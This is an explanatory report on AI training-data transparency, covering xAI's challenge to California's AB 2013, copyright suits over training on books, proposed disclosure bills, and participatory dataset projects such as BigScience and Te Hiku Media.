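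The statute requires a "high-level summary" but doesn't define the phrase, and it sets no penalties of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and noted in January 2026 that the attorney general had issued no guidance. According to Popular AI, the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance. The attorney general could therefore sue a company over an inadequate summary without first explaining what an adequate one contains. Legislators have also considered a more demanding bill, AB 412, which would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) criticises the bill for this requirement.

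### What the companies published

According to Popular AI, OpenAI describes the data for all its systems in one statement, which lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Customers can't use this to compare OpenAI's models, although California says comparison is the law's purpose. OpenAI also says it began collecting data around 2018, but its European summary for GPT-6 Astra gives a start date for crawled data five years earlier.

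Sokhansanj describes Anthropic's disclosure as high-level too, though less so than OpenAI's. Neither company sued.

xAI published its own disclosure on 30 December 2025, the day after it filed its complaint, inside a document called its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The disclosure names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. xAI told the court that it had posted this as a precaution and that it "does not reveal its trade secrets". By December 2026, the company had also published a summary under the EU's template. Any dataset or website that xAI named there has stopped being a secret in California as well.

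### The three claims

xAI calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). According to Goodwin's (2026) summary of the complaint, xAI says that developers invest heavily in finding good sources that their competitors don't use, and in keeping those sources secret.

xAI first claims that California's law, which offers companies no payment, takes their property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. xAI argues that a secret's whole value lies in keeping others out, so forcing a company to publish one is as much a taking as seizing a building.

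In case the court rejects that comparison, xAI also relies on an older test that weighs the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic loss, and the nature of the government's action. The company says it began developing models in early 2023, before a legislator introduced the bill in January 2024, and that its rivals would benefit most.

Sokhansanj agrees that applying the law to older models could strengthen the claim, because companies had no warning when they built them. That helps xAI most with Grok-1 and Grok-2, which it released before the governor signed the bill in September 2024. Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out in 2025, so xAI had at least some notice while working on them, though it may have gathered part of their data earlier.

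CAIDP, a group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI wants to treat personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from other people as its own secrets. The objection has some moral force, but trade-secret law does not require every part of a trade secret to be secret. xAI cites a California federal case holding that a novel combination of public information can qualify. By that reasoning, xAI has a better claim to keep its combination of sources secret than to withhold the name of any one public website among them.

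The speech claim rests on the First Amendment, which protects the right to stay silent as well as to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three tests a court could apply, and the outcome depends heavily on which one it uses.

| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass. |
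| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Some laws pass. |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure reasonably relates to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass. |

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It says California makes it deliver a message it would rather not deliver, and that the exemptions show favouritism, since the state lets the makers of aviation and military systems keep their secrets but not the makers of creative-writing tools. It also points to a legislative analysis that mentions finding bias in data, and infers that California hopes to influence what Grok says. Sokhansanj considers the argument from the exemptions weak, because exempting defence systems does not obviously favour any viewpoint.

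xAI argues that the summaries would not help consumers, whichever legal test applies, because consumers care how a model performs. It publishes test results for its models and says these are more useful.

Finally, xAI claims that the law is too vague to obey. AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it can't tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. The law also refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development", which could be a much larger collection.

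This is hard to reconcile with xAI's property claim. If 100 words satisfy the law, xAI can comply without revealing a trade secret, and it says its existing disclosure revealed none. A taking would occur only if California demanded something closer to the 100 pages, which the state had not said it would do.

### The ruling of March 2026

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, but xAI won a preliminary point about its standing to sue. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), California argued that xAI had no standing but would not rule out enforcing the law against it. The judge decided that this left xAI facing a credible threat of enforcement.

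xAI lost on trade secrets because its claim lacked detail. Its complaint conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" and argued that the differences matter. But it did not allege that xAI's own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Judge Bernal criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). He accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), so a better-documented claim might succeed.

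American courts can receive evidence under seal, so a company can try to prove that it has a trade secret without disclosing it publicly. xAI's own motion cites an order protecting training data in a copyright case against OpenAI. xAI could have offered to show the judge one valuable source in confidence, but it relied on generalities. This is weak evidence that it had nothing better, since its lawyers may have thought the general argument was enough.

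Bernal took the speech claim more seriously. Because AB 2013 makes companies address the public directly, he started from strict scrutiny and asked whether an exception applied. He found that the summaries are probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between models on the market. A labour federation that supported the bill had made the remark about biased data, and nothing in the statute regulates what a model may say.

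He then applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary, and gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data.

Experiments on training data only partly support that example, because the absence of a subject predicts poor answers better than its presence predicts good ones. xAI is right that test results would be more informative. The judge acknowledged that further evidence might show that the summaries are of limited use or that the law requires more than it needs to, and he wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim.

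xAI's vagueness claim failed for now. The judge noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint and that the twelve topics give developers a fairly precise list. He left the difference between "training" and "development" for later.

Treating the summaries as commercial speech means supporters of disclosure must defend the law as a way to inform shoppers, who are among the people least likely to read a summary. Novelists, researchers and voters have stronger reasons to want the information, but they are not buying anything when they ask for it. A future law written mainly for them might face strict scrutiny.

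### The appeal and the federal government

xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that factual information to help people choose a product is "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The state also said that xAI had still not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

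Outside groups filed briefs supporting the law. In one, *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), scholars and advocacy organisations dispute xAI's definition of commercial speech as only speech that proposes a sale. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises another, which argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems, and that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that spread accurate information about products. The institute says such laws help people both as consumers and as citizens. The argument about consumers is the safer one to make in court.

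In its September reply, xAI argued that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. California's position is weak on this point. The state defends the law as a request for general descriptions, but the statute says the summary is "not limited to" the twelve topics, and the state has declined to say that xAI's short disclosure is enough.

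By 28 November, the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, and the lower court has paused its proceedings until the Ninth Circuit rules. In the meantime, developers must keep posting summaries.

The same court has ruled both ways on earlier disclosure laws. In 2019, it upheld a city's rule that phone shops warn customers about radiation guidelines. In 2024, it blocked a California law that made social-media companies report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are more willing to accept rules about how a product works than rules that make a company adopt the government's view of a disputed subject. AB 2013 mostly requires factual disclosures, so it should be easier to defend than the social-media law.

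Their distinction also affects what legislators could add. A rule that developers publish the share of pages each filter removed would require them to disclose a fact. xAI would have a much better case against a rule that developers assess whether their data is biased, because that would require a judgement. Orr's proposal that developers explain their data choices falls somewhere between the two, though California already requires developers to give limited reasons by stating the purpose of each dataset and of any cleaning.

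The federal government could also threaten California's law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). In April 2026, the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado (Axios, 2026, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*). Colorado then agreed not to enforce its law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request for an injunction. In August, the department backed xAI again, against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

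Neither of those laws is about training data, but the Colorado case shows that federal support can win a company a reprieve before a judge rules. Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws had failed as of the Colorado intervention. Some members of both parties instead want national rules on disclosing training data. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe their bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set those rules.

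### What a rival could learn from each kind of disclosure

How much a rival would gain from "dataset information" depends heavily on whether it learns the types of source a developer used, the names of those sources, the weight given to each in the training mix, or the rules for filtering the data. The lawyers have argued about dataset information as though it were one thing.

Knowing which types of source a developer uses is worth almost nothing to a rival. Every large developer uses web pages, licensed material and synthetic data, and xAI says it described its own data at this level without revealing a secret. If California accepts such summaries, as it has so far in practice, xAI's property claim has little basis.

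The names of sources can be more valuable to a rival. xAI's best example concerns legal data. Any developer would think of collecting judgments from court websites, but fewer might think of Justia, a free legal site, or of assembling a private collection of legal briefs. A rival with another developer's list of sources could compare it with its own list by computer and look only at the sources it lacked.

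How much a rival gains from learning the names of a developer's sources depends on whether it lacks the data and can get it. It almost certainly has Common Crawl already, which is why Open Future argues that the use of openly available data is not much of a secret. It can't copy an exclusive archive even if it knows the archive's name. A name is valuable when few people have thought of the source and anyone can get the data, as with an overlooked public archive or a publisher willing to sell to several companies.

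Developers learn from one another's lists. Meta built the first LLaMA mostly from sources that earlier language models had used, which it could do because other developers had named them. This supports xAI's argument better than anything in its motion. But those sources were mostly public collections that researchers had shared on purpose, and nobody has measured how much one obscure source improves a leading model. The gain may often be small, because a large web crawl already contains a little of almost everything.

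xAI told the court that competitors would also find its choice of "the best mixture" extremely valuable. Ai2's experiments support this up to a point, since good weights made training much faster and remained a useful starting point when some of the data changed. But a rival can also search for its own weights fairly cheaply.

The tokenizers that many developers release reveal some information about proportions anyway. The method of Hayase et al. works because each merge in a tokenizer shows which pair of neighbouring pieces of text was most frequent at that point in the tokenizer's training.

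An invented example shows how this limits the possible mixtures. Suppose that "t" followed by "h" makes up 3% of neighbouring pairs in English and 1% in code, while two spaces in a row make up 0.5% of pairs in English and 6% in code. The tokenizer merged the two spaces first. If *c* is the share of code, then:

6*c* + 0.5(1 − *c*) ≥ 1*c* + 3(1 − *c*)

This holds only if *c* is at least one third. A later merge might show that *c* is at most 40%. A tokenizer can contain tens of thousands of merges, and software looks for the shares that best fit all of them.

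Hayase et al. used this method to estimate that about 60% of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English. A tokenizer's data may not match the model's, especially when a company borrows the tokenizer. Meta extended OpenAI's tokenizer for Llama 3, so the early merges in Llama 3's tokenizer reflect OpenAI's choices. A rival can use this method to roughly estimate the mix of languages and code, but not the weights of particular collections of web pages, which are harder to guess.

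No developer appears to have been badly harmed by publishing its training mixture. Ai2 has released everything about Olmo 3, though it is a non-profit with no market share to lose. OpenAI published the proportions of each dataset in GPT-3's training mixture in 2020 and went on to become one of the leading AI companies. But it stopped publishing these proportions as competition grew. It may have thought they had become valuable, or it may have feared copyright suits.

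Filter rules may be worth more than the weights given to each data source. A rival that knew only Olmo 3's weight for web pages would not know which pages Ai2 had discarded or repeated, and would therefore lack most of the recipe. xAI says its cleaning methods reveal which data it believes improves its models. That is plausible, but xAI gave the court no figures, and experiments with public filters can't show what a private one is worth.

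The better-supported claims to secrecy concern information that AB 2013 does not clearly demand. The law does not mention weights, and it requires developers to disclose whether and why they cleaned their data, but not the rules they used. The main conflict is over sources, because the law's first disclosure topic could call for an answer as general as "the public web" or for a list of websites. MLex's *xAI files reply, asks court to enjoin California AI data disclosure law* (2026) quotes xAI as including where it gets its data among the secrets it must protect.

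California could settle much of this by making developers name their large public datasets and letting them withhold the names of small, unusual sources. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53, the state's law on safety disclosures by the most advanced developers, already allows companies to redact trade secrets. Companies would be tempted to redact too much, but the state could reduce that temptation by requiring each developer to publish the number of sources it withheld and their combined share of the training tokens. A company that withheld twelve sources supplying 3% of its data could believably claim to be protecting its discoveries, while one that withheld 90% would have to explain itself to the attorney general.

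## Whether disclosure helps copyright owners

Letting developers withhold the names of small, unusual sources would protect their discoveries, but a novelist might not learn whether her own book was used for training. To win a copyright case in the United States, she has to show that the developer copied the book. The developer holds the records that would prove this, and she normally can't see them until she has sued.

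### What an author has to prove

A chatbot's output resembling a book isn't enough to prove copying, because copyright law allows two people to create similar works independently. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on training data, a copyright owner must either have direct evidence of copying or both show that the developer had access to her work and offer substantial evidence that the developer copied it. One way to show access is to prove that the work circulated widely, which a bestselling novelist can do easily but an illustrator with a few hundred followers probably can't.

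A training-data summary rarely fills this gap, because it does not list individual works. Even when a source is named, an owner can be unsure whether their work was used. Ai2 discarded most of Common Crawl when it made Olmo 3, so finding a page in that archive is weak evidence that a model trained on it. The EU form's questions about opt-outs cover a developer's general policy, not how it treated any particular book.

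Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, argues that transparency helps copyright owners mainly when it lets them find out whether a particular work is in a dataset. A summary could in theory list the title, author and web address of every item, but for scraped pages these details are often wrong or missing. Publishing the whole dataset would let owners check for their works, but it would also give the public free copies of them.

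### What lawsuits have revealed

The best example of a disclosure that helped authors is Meta's report on the first LLaMA, which listed Books3 as a source of the model's training data. The makers of the Pile, a dataset that included Books3, had said that these books came from a pirate library. In July 2023, the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden used these two disclosures to sue Meta.

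The writers sued OpenAI on the same day with much less evidence. OpenAI had not named the book collections it used, so the writers argued that collections that large must have come from pirate libraries. They also pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books. They were able to sue without fuller disclosure, but they had to infer where the books came from.

Once a case is under way, the owner's lawyers can demand documents. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, these showed that Meta had tried to license books from publishers, found it harder than expected, and turned to pirate libraries with the approval of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three other authors began in 2024, the court found that Anthropic had downloaded over seven million copies of books from pirate sites to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog" of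 buying them. In 2024 Anthropic switched to buying millions of print books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages.

No training-data summary contains anything this specific. But even a lawsuit may not produce a full answer. By a hearing in September 2026, Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used to train its AI. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge told Meta's lawyer the likelihood that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

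A monthly magazine would publish 204 issues in 17 years. The judge expressed doubt but did not find that Meta had hidden anything, and a search for whole issues might miss articles that Meta had collected separately from the web. The owner still depends on how thoroughly the developer searches, although a judge can order it to search again.

### What the courts have decided

US law permits "fair use" of a copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's market. By June 2026, the Judiciary Committee's staff knew of only three cases in which a trial court had ruled directly on whether AI training is fair use. An appeals court has since decided one of them.

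| Case | Ruling | Evidence that mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, trial court, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not | Where the developer got its copies |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, trial court, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, given the evidence in this case | Whether the model would harm the market for the books |
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, appeals court, September 2026 | Training a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's case summaries was not fair use | What the developer copied, and that it meant to compete |

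In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup accepted that Anthropic had used the books to create something different. He also allowed it to scan the print books it had bought. But he ruled that a later legitimate use could not excuse the piracy, and found that Anthropic had kept pirated books whether or not it trained on them.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion instead of going to trial over the pirated copies. A second judge approved the settlement in July 2026, rejecting objections that it was too small (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026). The settlement pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them (AP, 2026). Owners could look up their titles in a list on the settlement's website. The case therefore disclosed the books title by title, and most of the people it helped did not have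 to investigate anything themselves.

A list of the books Anthropic trained on would not have been enough to expose the piracy, because it would have left out books the company downloaded but never used and would not have shown where the others came from. For these authors, knowing where the copies came from was more useful than knowing they were used in training.

The writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey* did not need to prove copying, because Meta did not dispute that it had copied their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against them because they "presented no meaningful evidence on market dilution", the danger that a model will flood the market with competing books. He wrote that copyright owners with better evidence would often win. Meta's disclosure that it used Books3 had helped the writers bring their case, but it was not evidence of how many sales they would lose.

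Mixture weights might help a copyright owner slightly. If a developer had repeated a collection of romance novels five times in training, their publisher could argue that the developer valued them more than ordinary web text. The publisher would still have to show that the model's output competed with its novels.

The third case shows that copying is much easier to prove when both sides can examine the training material. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, trained its search tool on about 25,000 legal memos. Their writers had taken questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions on its Westlaw service. ROSS's own expert said that the questions matching 2,830 headnotes closely resembled those headnotes but differed from the opinions. The trial judge compared the texts and found that ROSS had clearly copied 2,243 of the headnotes.

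Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used Westlaw's headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw did and hoped to replace it. She also noted that ROSS's tool was not generative AI, since it only returned passages from existing opinions.

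Lawyers expect to test her reasoning in the pending cases against chatbot developers, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. That rule matters more for a one-sentence statement of law than for a novel, so even if the court did misapply it, that might not help chatbot developers much.

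The law on chatbots remains unsettled. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that in June 2026 the authors in *Kadrey* asked for permission to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, because courts had already reached different conclusions. Buick mainly argues that transparency can do no more than help owners enforce whatever rights they have, so its value to them depends on what the higher courts decide.

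### Why vagueness pays

Until the courts settle the matter, a developer that discloses its training data takes a large financial risk. US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, and more if the infringement was wilful. For 100,000 books, that is $75 million to $3 billion.

Suppose that publishing a list of those books creates a 50% chance of a lawsuit that costs the developer $3,000 a book, and that publishing a vague summary instead reduces the chance to 10%. The expected cost is $150 million with the list and $30 million with the summary. The vague summary therefore saves the developer an expected $120 million, far more than the likely penalty under California's disclosure law. The EU's fines could exceed that saving, but only if the AI Office rejects vague summaries.

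If courts clearly ruled that training on lawfully acquired books is fair use, developers would face much less risk and have much less reason for secrecy. If courts clearly ruled against developers, they would need licences for the books in new models and could then name those books safely, but they would have even more reason to hide what they had trained old models on.

Buick notes a widespread suspicion that companies keep their training data secret mainly because they fear liability, whatever they say about competition and safety. Meta's timing is suggestive, since it released Llama 2 without a table of sources eleven days after the writers sued over Books3. Meta had probably decided to leave out the table before the lawsuit, but it must already have known that Books3 was a legal risk. Other developers could see that Meta had been sued after naming Books3 as a source.

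Some developers may avoid creating records that copyright owners could use as evidence. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* investigation's finding that many companies do not document their training data "even internally", for fear of finding personal information or copyrighted material. A law that only requires developers to disclose what they know gives them a reason not to keep records, so it needs to require record-keeping too.

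### California's AB 412

California legislators considered giving owners a way to learn, without suing, whether developers had used their work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state assembly, introduced AB 412 in February 2025. As it stood on 28 May 2026, the bill would have made developers document every registered work they knew they had used, and make reasonable efforts to identify others and their owners. Owners could also have sent a developer a work's fingerprint, a compact code representing its distinctive features, to be compared with the developer's data.

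The bill's sponsors included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Concept Art Association, which represents illustrators. They argued that many artists cannot afford to sue some of the world's richest companies just to find out whether they have a claim. The illustrators' group added that developers would benefit too, because they could reassure owners whose work they had not used and negotiate with the others. Bauer-Kahan told a hearing that the bill would not make developers pay owners and "doesn't change copyright law at all", according to CalMatters.

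The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, answered that compliance was impossible. In a letter to the Senate's privacy committee, EFF (2026) pointed out that the US Copyright Office has no system for searching registered works automatically and in bulk. One registration may cover many photographs with little detail about each, and an owner may register a work after the developer has finished checking. EFF added in a Techdirt article that software companies can register code without making it public. The group feared that large companies would hire staff to attempt the task while independent developers gave up.

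Transparency Coalition.AI, which supported the bill, replied that companies have used fingerprints to match text, images and sound for about 30 years, and that any competent data team keeps records of its sources. This answers only part of EFF's objection. Matching a file an owner has submitted is feasible, but working out who owns every photograph in a web crawl is much harder.

The legislators accepted that distinction. In June, they removed the duty to compile a list and kept the duty to answer owners. Under the final text, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), an owner would prove her identity and give the registration number of her work. The developer would have 30 days to answer this membership query by searching its datasets for exact or substantially similar copies and telling her what it found. If it failed to answer, she would have to give it another 30 days to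 comply before she could sue for $1,000 per violation, with each further day without an answer counting as another violation.

Those amendments met most of EFF's technical objections, because the owner would tell the developer what to look for. The remaining problem was that the bill exempted owners from sending a copy in a form suitable for training, which is understandable when they are objecting to training, but a developer can't search for an unpublished photograph using only its registration number. A small, low-quality image or a digital fingerprint might have been enough, and the bill let developers ask for further information they reasonably needed.

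The amended bill would also have left out many artists, since it covered only registered works and some old sound recordings. An owner would at least have known whether to pay for a lawyer, but she would not have learned where the developer got its copy, the issue that decided *Bartz*.

EFF also argued that owners did not need the bill because they had already filed more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies, and courts had been willing to make assumptions against developers when the contents of the data were unclear. Those suits show that some owners can sue, but not how many others gave up for lack of evidence or money. Class actions reduce this difficulty, as they did for the owners of 482,000 books, but someone still needs enough evidence to start one.

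Opponents also argued that AB 412 conflicted with federal law, which prevents states from creating rights equivalent to copyright. The Judiciary Committee's staff thought the bill would probably survive this objection because it did not forbid training or require payment. They were less sure whether a court would find that it obstructed the aims of federal copyright law.

The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026. LegiScan's *CA AB412* records that the Senate Appropriations Committee then held the bill on 13 August, but lists no reason. The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

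### Subpoenas, presumptions and safe harbours

A federal law would avoid the conflict between state and federal copyright rules. Under the proposed TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, an owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work could ask a court clerk for a subpoena without first filing a lawsuit. The developer would then have to give her copies of the works in question, or records that identified them with certainty.

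The subpoena would work better alongside a public summary. If a developer disclosed that it had used a certain collection of books, an author whose novel was in that collection would have good grounds for her request. The detailed answer would go only to her, so rivals would not see the developer's other sources. The main risk is the volume of requests, since training data can include works by millions of people. A developer that kept a searchable index could answer many of them automatically.

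Under the TRAIN Act, if a developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that the developer had copied the work unless it could prove otherwise. This would reverse the incentive to keep poor records, because a company without records would have trouble disproving the claim.

French senators proposed a broader presumption in December 2025. Under their bill, a court would presume that an AI company had used a work if some indication, such as the model's output, made this plausible. That would ease the burden on owners but risk more mistakes. Models can complete a passage without having trained on it, and a small company that adapts somebody else's model may have no records of the original training. A presumption is fairer when it applies only to a developer that was legally required to keep records and did not, or that refused to search them. Even then, it should establish only that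 the developer used the work, leaving the court to decide whether the use was lawful.

A safe harbour would encourage disclosure by limiting the liability of developers that disclose honestly. Congress could, for instance, cap damages at $750 for any work that a developer had listed accurately before anyone sued. In the example of 100,000 books, the developer's maximum loss would fall from $3 billion to $75 million. At a 50% chance of a lawsuit, publishing the list would have an expected cost of $37.5 million, close to the $30 million cost of staying vague.

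Under this bargain, owners would give up most of what they might have won. If the cap covered pirated copies, a company could also download a library of pirated books, disclose this and pay less than some shops charge for the books. A fairer version would protect only developers that had acquired their copies lawfully. But those developers also have the best chance of winning on fair use, so they might not need much encouragement to disclose.

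Licensing gives both sides a reason to be open, since a developer can safely name a work it has paid for. AB 412 would have exempted a model if its developer had obtained training licences for every registered work it used. But an owner can refuse, as Thomson Reuters did when ROSS asked for a licence, and negotiations can be slow, as Meta found with book publishers. For small works, the payment could be less than the cost of agreeing on it. If a developer offered $100 million for a billion web images, each would earn ten cents. A collecting society could negotiate for many owners at once, and would need a reasonably accurate list of works to divide the money. Buick warns that large developers might also strike preferential deals with the owners of big archives, leaving smaller rivals without access.

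### The British debate

In December 2024, the UK government proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, and requiring developers to be more transparent in return. Many writers and musicians opposed the plan. In 2025, the House of Lords voted repeatedly to add a disclosure duty to a bill on data, at the urging of Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords. The House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, rejected the duty each time. The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act required the government only to report on the subject.

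That report, published in March 2026, found that the creative industries wanted more transparency but disagreed about what developers should publish. It concluded that the government needed to do more work before choosing a long-term policy. The government also announced a review of how creators can control the use of their work online, including best practice on disclosing training data.

Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for a legal duty to disclose copyrighted works in enough detail for creators to identify their own, enforce their rights and negotiate payment. The petition passed 10,000 signatures in August 2026, which obliged the government to respond. In its reply on 27 August, the government accepted that transparency "can help right holders assert their rights" but did not commit to a legal duty. It was still considering what information owners would find useful and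 what developers could reasonably provide.

The American cases answer some of these questions. Copyright owners need to know whether a developer used their work and where the developer got the copy, and the developer can tell them privately. The government can require developers to keep records of both before it decides whether training should require permission. If it waits, the records for models already in use may no longer exist.

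## What participatory data projects have achieved

Governments may take years to decide whether training requires permission, but developers can already ask for it and let other people help choose the data before training starts. A few projects have tried one or both, but none of them built a frontier model. As of December 2026, there is no public record of anyone outside a frontier developer setting the mixture weights of its model. The leading companies keep those weights secret, so one of them could have consulted people privately, though it would have had every reason to publicize doing so.

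| Project | Who took part | What they could decide | Did it bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience, an international research project | Over 1,000 volunteers | Languages, sources and filter settings | Yes |
| Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster | Māori speakers and organisations | Who may use their recordings | Only developers that need its licence |
| Mímir, a Norwegian study | Rights holders' organisations | Whether researchers could use and release their texts | Yes |
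| Apertus, a Swiss public model | Website owners | Whether their pages stayed in the data | Yes |
| GPT-NL, a Dutch public model | News publishers and other data owners | Whether to supply text, and on what terms | Yes |
| Open Future's online assembly | Over 260 people | Which principles to support for regulating AI | No |
| Collective Constitutional AI, an Anthropic experiment | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for post-training | It shaped a trial model |

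### Volunteers who chose the sources

BigScience, the project that trained BLOOM, came closest to letting a wide group choose a large model's pretraining data. It ran for a year from May 2021. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the report on the model, over 1,200 people registered and hundreds contributed directly. They included linguists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists, but all had chosen to join, and more came from the United States than from any other country.

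The organisers of the BigScience ROOTS corpus started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it, provided they selected its sources and guided the processing. At events run with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, participants found and described 252 sources and suggested 456 websites that mattered locally. The resulting dataset contains 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023, *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*).

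Native speakers also set the filters for web text in 13 languages, using a tool that showed them which documents each setting would remove. The aim was to keep anything people had written for other people, whatever its subject or grammar. For the filter against pornographic spam, speakers compiled their own word lists and avoided general terms about sexuality. The *BLOOM* report cites the problems Dodge and colleagues found with C4's banned-word list. The filters removed 5% of the Basque documents and 49% of the Bengali ones.

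The volunteers' carefully chosen sources supplied 62% of BLOOM's training text. The team took the other 38% from a general web crawl, partly to keep the model comparable with earlier ones and partly because the volunteers' sources left it about a third short of the text its computing budget called for.

This shortage hurt African languages most. English made up 30% of the data, while the Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, made up 0.03%, according to Slator's *BLOOM AI Language Model*. The dataset had 170 kilobytes of Chitumbuka, a language spoken mainly in Malawi and Zambia, which is less text than a short novel. A vote to increase Chitumbuka's weight would have achieved almost nothing, because even seven passes over that text would come to little more than a megabyte, compared with 485 gigabytes of English.

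The volunteers' choices were binding largely because the volunteers were also the developers. Data owners outside the project had less certain protection. The international network that Jernite and colleagues designed to govern the data was not fully in place when training began. The team instead asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission. It could redistribute only 223 of the 498 datasets.

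Training BLOOM took three and a half months and 1.08 million chip-hours on a French public supercomputer. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, that would cost roughly $1.6 million to $3.2 million, not counting the volunteers' time. The model had 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. Because the project lasted only a year, the language groups had no second round to revise their choices after seeing where the model was weak. In 2025, the Apertus team still named BLOOM as one of the few open models trained on many languages.

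### Māori speech under a Māori licence

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in northern New Zealand, has given a community firmer control over much less data. Its Kōrero Māori project led to a synthetic voice that speaks Māori, and then to Papa Reo, a seven-year project to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that a government ministry funds Papa Reo and that the project is the only one of its kind not led by a university.

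Te Hiku Media controls how its data is used through a licence named after kaitiakitanga, the Māori idea of guardianship. Under the terms of its transcription service, Kaituhi, people who upload recordings remain guardians of those recordings and may share them within their organisation as Māori custom allows. Nobody may use the service to build Māori datasets or language models, so a company may not transcribe thousands of hours of Māori radio with Kaituhi and train a chatbot on the result.

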